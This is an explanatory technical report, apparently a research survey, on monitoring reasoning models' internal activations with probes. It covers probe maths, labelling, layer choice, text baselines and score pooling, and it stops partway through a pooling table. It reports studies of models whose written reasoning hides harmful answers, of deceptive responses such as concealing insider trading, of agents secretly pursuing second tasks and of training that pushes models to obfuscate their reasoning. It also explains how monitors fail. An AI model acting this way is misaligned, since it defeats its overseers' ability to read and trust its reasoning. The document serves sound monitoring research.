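# Monitoring a model's internal activations during step-by-step reasoning: feasibility, cost and effect on task performance

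## What activation monitoring reads, and why written reasoning is not enough

Activation monitoring checks what a language model is doing by reading the numbers it computes internally, and not only the text it writes. It is especially relevant to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (the chain of thought) before giving a final answer. Those steps can run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and for every token the model computes a series of vectors, its activations. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, distinguish two kinds of monitor. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. An activation monitor, or probe, is a much smaller classifier that takes the first model's activations as input, so it reuses work the model has already done.

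### From a token to a stack of vectors

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share one design. The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes it up the stack. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running vector is the token's residual stream. Later work takes this description from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

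A layer makes two additions. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives them in roughly this form, where $x^{l}$ is the token's vector as it enters layer $l$:

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l})$$

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

Attn stands for attention, the only part of the layer that brings in information from other tokens. According to *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), attention draws only on the current token and those before it, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on the current token alone. The equations leave out the earlier tokens' vectors, which attention also needs, and the rescaling that real models apply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that attention moves and combines information across the text,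 while MLPs often transform features or retrieve facts. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token, and starts again with that token as the newest input.

A reasoning trace yields one residual stream vector per token at the input to each layer. Because layers add to the stream, the vector at any layer is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, though a layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so a token's activations are final as soon as the model has processed it. A monitor can therefore score the five-hundredth token of a trace before the model writes the next one.

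The additive structure is a reason to try simple linear methods, but it does not guarantee that a property such as harmful intent will appear as a single direction in the space of activations. Researchers have to test this experimentally for each property.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, meaning that each activation is a list of 8,192 numbers. To get a sense of scale, suppose that this model stores each number in two bytes and writes a trace of 20,000 tokens, which a monitor divides into 400 reasoning steps of 50 tokens each.

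| Quantity | One layer | All 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per token | 8,192 | 655,360 |
| Data per token | 16 KB | 1.3 MB |
| Data per 50-token step | 0.8 MB | 66 MB |
| Vectors per trace | 20,000 | 1.6 million |
| Data per trace | 328 MB | 26 GB |

The text of the whole trace would fit in perhaps 100 KB. Someone has to decide which layers the monitor reads and how much of the result to store, since it does not need to read or store all 26 GB of activations.

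### What a linear probe computes

The simplest probe sits at one layer, takes the activation $h$ and returns a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation $h$. The product $w \cdot h$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The constant $b$ shifts the total, and the sigmoid maps it to the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction, and the probe measures how far the activation extends in that direction.

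Suppose activations had three numbers instead of 8,192, and a probe for harmful intent had weights (0.8, −0.4, 1.2) and $b$ = −1.6. For a token with activation (2, −1, 0.5), the products are 1.6, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 2.6. Adding $b$ leaves 1.0, and the sigmoid of 1.0 is 0.73. For a second token with activation (0.5, 1, −0.5), the products are 0.4, −0.4 and −0.6, the total after adding $b$ is −2.2, and the score is 0.10. We can read 0.73 as a 73% chance of harm only if someone has checked the scores against real outcomes on similar data.

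The weights are learned from labelled examples. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, took the activation at the last token of each sentence of reasoning, compressed it to 50 numbers, and fitted a logistic regression (the standard procedure for choosing $w$ and $b$) to predict whether the final answer would be safe. Fitting the probe does not change the reasoning model. Without compression, the probe in the 70-billion-parameter example would have 8,193 parameters. More elaborate probes tend to end with the same weighted sum. Alfano and colleagues' probe has about 350,000 parameters, most of them in the stages before that sum, which include a small recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier tokens.

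Even a very accurate probe shows only that information is present in a model's activations, not that the model uses it to produce its answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used linear probes to decode information such as which arithmetic operation a model was performing at each step of a school mathematics problem. When a linear probe fails, the information may be missing, or it may be in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick out. Presence may be enough for monitoring, because an alarm can be useful even if what it detects does not cause the model's output. But a probe that relies on something merely correlated with harm can stop working when the prompts change.

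### Two measures of a monitor

Most of the research reports a probe's quality as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one.

A probe might score three harmful traces 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair a harmful trace with a harmless one. The 0.9 is higher than all four harmless scores, and the 0.7 and the 0.4 are each higher than three. The harmful trace therefore scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of 83%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect ranking 100%.

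The probe's AUROC of 83% does not depend on an alarm threshold, but a working monitor needs one. With a threshold of 0.6, the probe catches two of the three harmful traces and flags one of the four harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 reduces the false-positive rate to zero, but the probe then catches only one of the three harmful traces.

When harmful traces are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. If a service handles 10,000 harmless traces for every 10 harmful ones, a false-positive rate of 5% produces 500 false alarms. Even if a probe caught all 10 harmful traces, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

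### The case for just reading the text

Reading a model's written reasoning is simpler than monitoring its activations. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine test tasks for methods that try to get more out of a chain of thought than reading it does, yet they still count "just read the chain of thought" among the best safety techniques available. A text monitor needs a plain-language instruction and a copy of the trace, but no access to the model's internals and no labelled activations. When it raises an alarm, a person can read the passage and judge it, whereas a score of 0.73 from an activation monitor gives them no passage to judge.

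The written reasoning also does not have to be a true record of the computation. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) states that irrelevant passages do no damage and that unwritten reasoning is acceptable on tasks that are not dangerous. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) requires only that, whenever a model succeeds at a harmful action that requires reasoning, the incriminating part of that reasoning is written in a form that a monitor can read. A model that can only carry out a complicated attack by thinking it through in writing will leave evidence, whatever else it writes.

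This is a good argument, but it depends on several conditions holding at once. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five, including that complex reasoning has to pass through the text and that the text reflects the actual computation. The first of these two would fail if a model reasoned in internal vectors without writing the reasoning out, and the second would fail if the text were a rationalisation after the fact or contained hidden codes.

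### Where text and answer come apart

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, measured how often written reasoning is misleading. They ran seven open reasoning models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, on two collections of safety prompts, and used a classifier to label each chain of thought and final answer as safe or harmful. In 3 to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the two did not match, which the paper defines as safe-looking reasoning followed by a harmful answer. The paper also tracks the reverse, unsafe-looking reasoning followed by a safe answer, which would cause a false alarm in a monitor that relied on the written reasoning.

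Two of their examples show what that 3 to 12% can include. Asked for prank-call ideas, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote in its reasoning that it should keep them harmless, then suggested posing as a stranded hiker in need of help. Asked to simulate cyberbullying for research, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote a plan to avoid "actual harmful content", then produced messages urging suicide. The second case is plainly serious, but the first could just as well be a quirk of the labelling. A classifier supplied all the labels, so some of the mismatches must be noise. In both cases, the written reasoning included a sensible intention that the answer did not follow, which doesn't look much like concealment.

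Chan and colleagues describe a starker case. In its reasoning, a model acknowledged that a request was illegal and that it should not respond, so someone reading the trace would have predicted a refusal, but the model then answered the request.

The argument for reading the text covers only harm that takes real reasoning to carry out, so these results do not refute it. But a model can write a cruel message without any chain of thought, and harmful answers of this kind are common enough to matter. The traces were short, with a median of 592 tokens on the safety prompts, so the 3 to 12% figure may not hold for a 20,000-token trace. It also may not hold for models larger than 32 billion parameters.

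Written reasoning can also omit what influenced an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases where a misleading hint had influenced a model's answer, and in 11.8% of them neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. The paper concludes that a complete monitor needs to check the answer, the reasoning and the activations. That seems sensible, though an influence missing from the text may still be hard to find in the activations. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) provides better evidence that activations can contain information the text leaves out. Its probes could decode a model's eventual answer with high confidence while the model was still writing reasoning that did not disclose it.

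Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested their probes on 508 cases where safe-looking reasoning preceded a harmful answer. The probes caught about 40% of these cases at a false-positive rate of 5%, leaving most undetected. Activation monitoring looks more like a supplement to reading the text than a replacement for it. Ivanova and colleagues likewise found that no single method did best on all their tasks.

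### Watching, intervening and training

A developer can use a probe's score in quite different ways, and the effect on the model's ordinary work depends on the use.

In read-only monitoring, the probe receives a copy of the activations and the model runs as before. The probe cannot alter the output, so it cannot lower accuracy on a task. It does use computing power and reduce speed somewhat. Alfano and colleagues gave the probe its own graphics processor and measured a 0.6% drop in the number of tokens a 501-billion-parameter model produced per second with 64 simultaneous users. Google has already added probes to production deployments of Gemini, according to the acknowledgements of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

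Intervening during generation means using the score to stop the model, redirect it to a safe reply, or steer it by adding, removing or limiting a direction in its activations. Intervention can also serve purposes other than safety. *Reasoning Theater* used probes to save tokens by ending the reasoning once the answer was settled. Intervening can reduce accuracy, because a false alarm interrupts a legitimate task, and steering changes a vector that every later layer reads, so it can impair abilities unrelated to the monitored property.

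Training on the score means making it part of the model's reward. This changes the model's weights, and so affects every answer it later gives, including those that no monitor checks. It can also make the probe less reliable, because rewarding low scores favours bad behaviour that the probe no longer detects as much as it favours better behaviour. Reinforcement learning can lead to obfuscation in written reasoning in a similar way.

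## Labelling reasoning steps and finding safety-relevant directions

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its builder must first choose which property to label. It can be a property of one reasoning step, such as whether the model voices a safety concern; of the coming answer, such as whether it is harmful; or of the model's aim, such as deception or reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing the task as intended). This choice determines where the labels come from and limits what a good test result can prove.

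### Choosing what to label

Step labels are the easiest to get. A person or a language model reads a sentence and notes whether it expresses a concern. These labels record only what the text shows, so the probe learns to find in the activations something a text monitor could have read. The builder has to assume that the same direction also responds when a model registers a danger without writing about it. This assumption matters more as models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning.

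To create answer labels, the builder lets the model finish, classifies the final answer as safe or harmful, and gives that label to every earlier step. Chan and colleagues trained their probes this way. A step that looks safe can therefore be labelled harmful, and a probe needs such examples to learn about safe-looking reasoning that ends in a harmful answer. But the final answer may not reflect the earlier steps. If a model leans towards refusing for 200 sentences and then gives a harmful answer, all 200 are labelled harmful. Stopping the reasoning after each step and making the model answer immediately gives finer labels but requires many more runs.

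The model's aim is the hardest to label, because no sentence reliably displays it. Early work on deception avoided this problem by telling the model what to aim for. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained one set of probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, a design taken from Zou and colleagues. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reused the design with 306 true statements. They cut the last five words from each statement and placed the rest in the assistant's reply, once after a system prompt that called the assistant honest and once after one that called it deceptive. The probe reads only the remaining fragment, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", which is the same in both versions, so any difference in the activations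 has to come from the system prompt.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in more realistic situations, including one where the model concealed insider trading. The AUROC was between 96% and 99.9%, and with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probes caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. The probes also sometimes flagged text that only discussed deception, and the researchers did not consider them a robust defence. This weakness is not surprising, because a model told to lie by its prompt is following instructions, and a probe trained on examples labelled this way may learn to detect the instruction.

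Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, set intent aside and label only knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. They accept several kinds of evidence for a belief: the conversation contains the fact, for instance in a tool's output; the model states the fact once they remove any pressure to deny it; or someone trained the belief into the model. When the fact is in the conversation, the label can be determined from the transcript alone, so the same labels work for any competent model. This allowed them to assemble 163,016 transcripts, mostly by adding a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to existing datasets and attaching a true or false reply. Based on a separate grading with Claude Fable 5, they estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain reasoning, which is the dataset's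 main weakness for monitoring reasoning.

The label "unsafe" can cover properties that need separate labels. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) compared harmful content with unsafe tool use, such as an agent paying an invoice it only had permission to review. At each layer, they found one direction for each kind of harm. The cosine similarity between the two (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) stayed near zero through most layers. Noise alone does not explain this, since directions from two halves of the same data had similarities of up to 0.81 in one model and 0.87 in another. A builder who labels only harmful content should therefore not expect the probe to detect unsafe tool use.

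### A dataset of labelled reasoning sentences

In *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, Chacón Menke, Phan and Kamioka (2025) gave about 500 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and collected 52,473 sentences of reasoning. They then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label each sentence with up to three of 20 behaviours, which produced 66,620 labels. The behaviours fall into six groups: interpreting the prompt and the user, assessing risk, managing the reasoning itself, moving towards a safe response, moving towards harmful compliance, and filler or anything else.

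The table shows a selection of behaviours. The third column gives the difference in harmfulness between final answers with and without the behaviour, in standard deviations (Cohen's d). A positive number means the behaviour is associated with more harmful answers. The last column gives the highest separation score across the layers shown for an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model.

| Behaviour | Labelled sentences | Link with harmful answers | Highest separation score |
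|---|---|---|---|
| States a safety concern | 5,287 | −0.42 | 0.12 |
| Speculates about the user's motive | 4,847 | −1.26 | 0.20 |
| Suspects that the user is testing it | 402 | −0.73 | 0.31 |
| Intends to refuse or act safely | 5,304 | −1.36 | 0.21 |
| Gives harmful details | 7,221 | +1.28 | 0.19 |
| Intends to comply with a harmful request | 168 | not reported | 0.14 |
| Neutral filler | 1,836 | +0.48 | 0.25 |

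The associations between the labels and harmful answers are mostly in the expected direction, which is some evidence that the labels are meaningful. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Gemini saw the first five sentences of the final answer while labelling the reasoning. The rarest label, for sentences that openly state an intention to comply with a harmful request, is also the most important one for a monitor to detect. It applies to only 168 sentences, about 0.3% of the total. The models usually refused, and when they did comply, they seem to have started on the details without first saying that they would.

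Chacón Menke and colleagues turned the labels into directions by running each sentence, with the text before it, through the model they wanted to monitor and averaging the activations over the sentence's tokens. For each behaviour, they then subtracted the average activation of the sentences without it from the average of those with it. They used sentences from all four models, and the resulting directions detected behaviours better than directions built from the monitored model's own sentences. One set of labels can therefore serve several models, but much of what each direction captures comes from the monitored model processing reasoning that other models wrote.

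The separation score is the average cosine similarity between the direction and sentences with the behaviour, minus the average for sentences without it. It does not measure how much the two groups overlap, so it cannot replace an AUROC or a false-positive rate. Filler scored 0.25 while stated safety concerns scored 0.12, which suggests that a high score partly reflects recognisable wording.

The result was similar for a harmless prompt about a gift for a ten-year-old girl who loves science. The direction for flagging a prompt as harmful was active over the first few tokens and then faded, as it did on other safe prompts. The paper suggests that the model may be screening the request. But every trace in the dataset responds to a harmful prompt, so the direction may only reflect how such traces begin.

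### Difference of means, with an example

The method that Chacón Menke and colleagues used is the simplest way to find a direction. With $\mu^{+}$ as the average activation of the examples that have the property and $\mu^{-}$ as the average of those that don't, the direction and the score are

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad s(h) = \theta \cdot h$$

A monitor also needs a threshold. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) sets it halfway between the two groups' average scores.

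Suppose that each activation had only two numbers. Three sentences that express a safety concern have activations (5, 2), (7, 4) and (9, 6), and three that do not have activations (2, 1), (4, 3) and (6, 5). The group averages are (7, 4) and (4, 3), and the direction is the difference between them, (3, 1). The sentence with activation (5, 2) scores 3 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 17. The average scores of the two groups are 25 and 15, and the threshold is the midpoint, 20.

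| Sentence | Activation | Score along (3, 1) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | (5, 2) | 17 | 3 |
| Concern | (7, 4) | 25 | 3 |
| Concern | (9, 6) | 33 | 3 |
| No concern | (2, 1) | 7 | 1 |
| No concern | (4, 3) | 15 | 1 |
| No concern | (6, 5) | 23 | 1 |

The probe classifies four of the six sentences correctly. It misses the concern that scores 17 and wrongly flags a sentence that scores 23. Another direction, (1, −1), separates the groups perfectly, as the last column shows. Both groups are spread out along the diagonal, perhaps because longer sentences raise both numbers, and a direction based only on the averages doesn't account for that spread.

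When both groups are normally distributed around their means, with equal spread in every direction, no linear score separates them better than the difference of means. This method has nothing to tune and works well with few examples. It especially suits matched pairs, such as the honest and deceptive versions of the Pluto sentence, because subtraction cancels whatever the two versions share.

### Logistic regression and principal components

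Logistic regression looks for the direction that best predicts the labels. With $y_i$ equal to +1 or −1 according to the label of example $i$, it chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot h_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is large for examples on the wrong side of the boundary, so the two misclassified sentences would pull the direction from (3, 1) towards (1, −1). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states more generally that logistic regression can separate the classes better when their averages alone do not separate them well.

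The second term penalises large weights, which matters a great deal when there are few examples. In a model whose activations have 5,120 numbers, a linear classifier without the penalty can almost always fit 200 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. One way to check whether a procedure is fitting noise is to repeat all of it with shuffled labels, as *Represented but misread* (2026) does. The AUROC on held-out examples should then fall to about 50%.

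Earlier work suggested that logistic regression finds better directions for detecting a behaviour, while difference of means finds better ones for causing it. Bajwa and Poesio compared both methods on one 8-billion-parameter model. The pattern held for deception and for recognising high-stakes situations but reversed for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). They attribute the reversal partly to the data. Both methods take little effort once the activations are saved, so it makes sense to try both.

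Principal component analysis works on matched pairs. It takes the difference $d_i = h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}$ within each pair, subtracts the average difference $\bar{d}$, and finds the direction along which the remainder varies most:

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \sum_i \left( v \cdot (d_i - \bar{d}) \right)^2$$

The method can go wrong when the pairs are badly matched. Suppose the builder in the example pairs (9, 6) with (2, 1), (7, 4) with (4, 3), and (5, 2) with (6, 5). The differences are (7, 5), (3, 1) and (−1, −3). Their average is still (3, 1), but subtracting it leaves (4, 4), (0, 0) and (−4, −4), so the main component is the diagonal, which is the variation the builder wanted to ignore. Some researchers first swap the order within randomly chosen pairs so that centring does not remove the average difference, but with pairs this uneven the diagonal would still skew the result. The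 method suits pairs that match closely in everything except the property, and it can find an axis even when nobody has recorded which member of a pair is which. The builder still needs a few labels to tell which end of the axis is dangerous.

A builder could also train a larger network on the same activations. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) give the usual objection that a flexible enough probe can learn to solve the task itself, so its success reveals little about the model. They also found that a probe using products of pairs of activation values beat a linear one by 17 to 20 points of AUROC at checking agreement between separate tokens. The objection matters more for understanding the model than for building an alarm, where the extra capacity is a problem mainly if it fits quirks of the training data.

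### Sparse autoencoders and single neurons

The methods so far need labels before they can find anything. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions first and leaves the labelling for later. It rewrites an activation $h$ as a long list of features $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping few features active. Each column of $W_d$ is then a direction that the builder can try to interpret from the texts that activate its feature. The autoencoder is useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for, or when an alarm should come with a readable reason. However, it requires a large training run and loses any information it fails to reconstruct. Bajwa and Poesio report that when Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues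 compared deception detectors, logistic regression on the raw activations did better than probes on autoencoder features.

Some other, newer methods need no labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without writing that it did. A builder could use such findings to decide what to label next.

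Neurons may make the extra training unnecessary. A neuron here is one of the units inside a layer's MLP. Each neuron $j$ computes one number $a_j$ and adds that multiple of a fixed vector $w_j$ to the residual stream:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, w_j$$

A monitor could read a single neuron's activation instead of a weighted sum of thousands. Researchers mostly gave up on this approach because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron to represent several unrelated concepts.

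In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He argues that most neurons with apparently mixed jobs started with a single one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then went on to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". He warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

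*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A list of the texts that activate it would look incoherent, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The paper also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

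The debate is unresolved. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% within the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. A neuron that is easy to describe can still account for only a tiny part of what the model does on a given token.

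*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) has the most relevant result for monitoring. Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text without labels. The neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They look like a reasonable start for a property that nobody has labelled yet, but once a few hundred good labels exist, logistic regression or a difference of means will probably do better.

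### Choosing layers

Researchers usually choose a layer by fitting a probe at each one and comparing the probes on held-out examples. Middle layers tend to perform best. In Chacón Menke and colleagues' Llama-based model, the separation scores peaked around layers 13 to 15 of 32, and their detector averages the similarities from those three layers. Jiao and Anderson likewise found that the signal for unsafe tool use peaked in intermediate layers and declined towards the last. The best layer also depends on the purpose. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection.

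Picking the best-scoring layer from a sweep makes that layer look better than it is. Suppose all 80 layers of a large model have a true AUROC of 70%, and a small test set measures each with a typical error of 3 points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would appear to reach about 77%. Neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller but not zero. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes models that decide whether to intervene, addresses this with nested cross-validation. It chooses the layer using only the training data, then tests it on examples that played no part in the choice.

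The alternative is to combine layers. A builder fits one linear probe per layer and then learns how much weight $\alpha_l$ to give each:

$$s = \text{sigmoid}\left(c + \sum_l \alpha_l \,(w_l \cdot h^{l} + b_l)\right)$$

For 80 layers this adds 81 parameters. The builder should fit them on examples that the per-layer probes have not seen, because otherwise the layers that overfit most will get the largest weights. One design that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested combines layers without learned weights. It takes probes from six layers spread evenly between 30% and 90% of the model's depth and averages those whose training error is low enough. Their strongest design is a small transformer that processes activations across tokens and layers together.

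Combining layers seems to help, though much of the gain may come from having more than one probe rather than from using several layers. On six collections of agent transcripts, Jiao and Anderson's single-layer probe averaged 80.7 on macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights the safe and unsafe classes equally. Their multi-layer version scored 86.2, but averaging several fitted probes scored nearly as high, at 85.4.

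### Testing on data from another source

Held-out examples from the same dataset are an easy test of a direction. The 52,473 sentences in Chacón Menke and colleagues' dataset come from about 500 prompts, so a random split would put neighbouring sentences from the same trace in both the training and test sets. Keeping all sentences from a prompt in the same set prevents this, but both sets still reflect the habits of whoever wrote the prompts.

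*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) shows how much those habits can matter. Its probes learned from the XSTest collection to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound alarming, and reached an AUROC of 88 to 93% there. On OR-Bench, a similar collection by other authors, the same probes reached 67 to 84%. A threshold set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. Jiao and Anderson saw a similar drop when they held each collection out of training and tested on it. Their multi-layer probe fell from 86.2 to 65.7, still ahead of the strongest rival safety classifier at 61.1.

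More varied training data seems to be at least part of the remedy. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on their 163,016 mostly artificial transcripts and tested them on agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. On one set of environments, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest text monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. However, their method goes beyond reading activations. After each action, it inserts a question about whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for, then compares the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

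### Comparing with a classifier that reads only the text

If a simple classifier can detect a property from the words alone, a probe's high AUROC is not evidence that the activations add anything. The standard baseline is a logistic regression on word counts, with rare words given more weight (TF-IDF). *Represented but misread* adds a classifier on surface statistics, such as sentence length and punctuation, and a probe on the average of the tokens' vectors before the first layer.

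Some probes barely beat these baselines. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier on a Gemma model's responses scored within 1 to 3 AUROC points of the activation probe. For a Llama model, it scored within 3 to 8 points. On XSTest, however, the best text classifier reached 73%, well below the probes.

The baseline must also be given the same text as the probe. *Why2Speak* found that probes beat a text classifier by a small margin before the model reasoned and by a wide margin afterwards. But the classifier was given only the prompt, while the later activations also reflected the reasoning. The result shows that the prompt alone did not determine the decision, but it does not show whether a classifier given the reasoning would have done just as well.

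Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model analyse 200 pieces of code for security flaws. They then fed the model its own output and averaged its activations over up to 256 tokens. Linear probes on these activations predicted whether the analysis identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data, and assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, with AUROCs between 84% and 98%. Classifiers that read only the words of the same passages did about as well. The probes' advantage over these classifiers was no larger when the model reread its own reasoning than when it read analyses by a 70-billion-parameter model.

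So the probes had detected what the passage was about, and nothing showed that they had detected how the model reached its answer. The set-up made this result likely, because the labels came from fixed rules about words and phrasing, and a classifier that sees the words would be hard to beat. In 170 of the 200 cases, the data preparation had kept only the text after the reasoning block, so the probes were mostly applied to the explanation that followed the reasoning. The study gives good reason to distrust a high AUROC on step labels, but it provides little evidence about whether activations contain information that the text leaves out.

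A cleaner test compares a lie with an honest statement that has the same text. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two models deny having the same hidden goal, which other researchers had trained into only one of them. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and no classifier that reads only the text could tell the lie from the honest denial, but their activation probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 99.5%. This is much stronger evidence that activations can add information missing from the text, although it concerns a final answer rather than a reasoning step.

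### Intervening on the direction

The last check is to change the activation along the direction and see whether the model behaves differently. Li and colleagues used mean ablation. If $u$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and $m$ is the average of $u \cdot h$ over other examples, they replaced each activation with

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + m\,u$$

This sets the activation's component along the direction to an ordinary value and leaves everything perpendicular to the direction unchanged. They applied it to the direction for identifying a vulnerability, at one layer, both while the model read the code and while it wrote its analysis.

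Ablating the direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Five random directions, used as a control because almost any disturbance can change a long generated text, changed between 5 and 11 verdicts each. In the 27 cases where the model had originally identified a vulnerability, ablation removed that step in 13. The p-values were 0.051 for the verdicts and 0.034 for the removed step, without correction for multiple tests, and only 36 of the 59 pairs of outputs had verdicts that could be compared. The direction probably influences the answer somewhat, but the evidence is weak, and Li and colleagues do not claim that it selectively controls this step.

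A monitor can work even if the direction it uses doesn't affect the model's behaviour. But a direction that does is less likely to reflect an accidental pattern in the training data, and only such a direction is worth trying for steering.

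## Turning token readings into a score for each reasoning step

A probe produces a score for every token, but a monitor has to score a sentence, a reasoning step or a whole trace. A pooling rule combines the token scores into one, and the choice of rule can determine whether the monitor works. In tests at Google DeepMind, a linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts when it averaged its scores over all tokens, but missed under 2% when it used a short moving average.

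The simplest option is to read only the latest token, but neighbouring tokens can score very differently. Chrabąszcz and colleagues scored every token of their reasoning traces and found that, without pooling, the score changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, an alarm would depend largely on which token the monitor read. One likely reason for the variation is that an activation also reflects the choice of the next word, which keeps changing even when the topic doesn't.

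A single token's reading is sometimes enough for short texts. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared pooling methods for detecting environmental, social and governance topics. The last token did best on environmental content, the easiest of the three tasks, perhaps because it carried a good summary of the sentence. The maximum across tokens did best on social and governance content.

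### Seven ways to combine token scores

Let $s_1, \dots, s_T$ be the scores of the tokens in a step or trace, and $h_t$ the activation at token $t$.

| Method | Formula |
|---|---|
| Last token | $s_T$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$ |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ |
| Cumulative maximum | $m_t = \max(m_{t-1}, s_t)$ |
| Exponential moving average | $a_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,a_{t-1}$, with $a_0 = 0$ |
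| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_t \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1} s_{t-k}$ |
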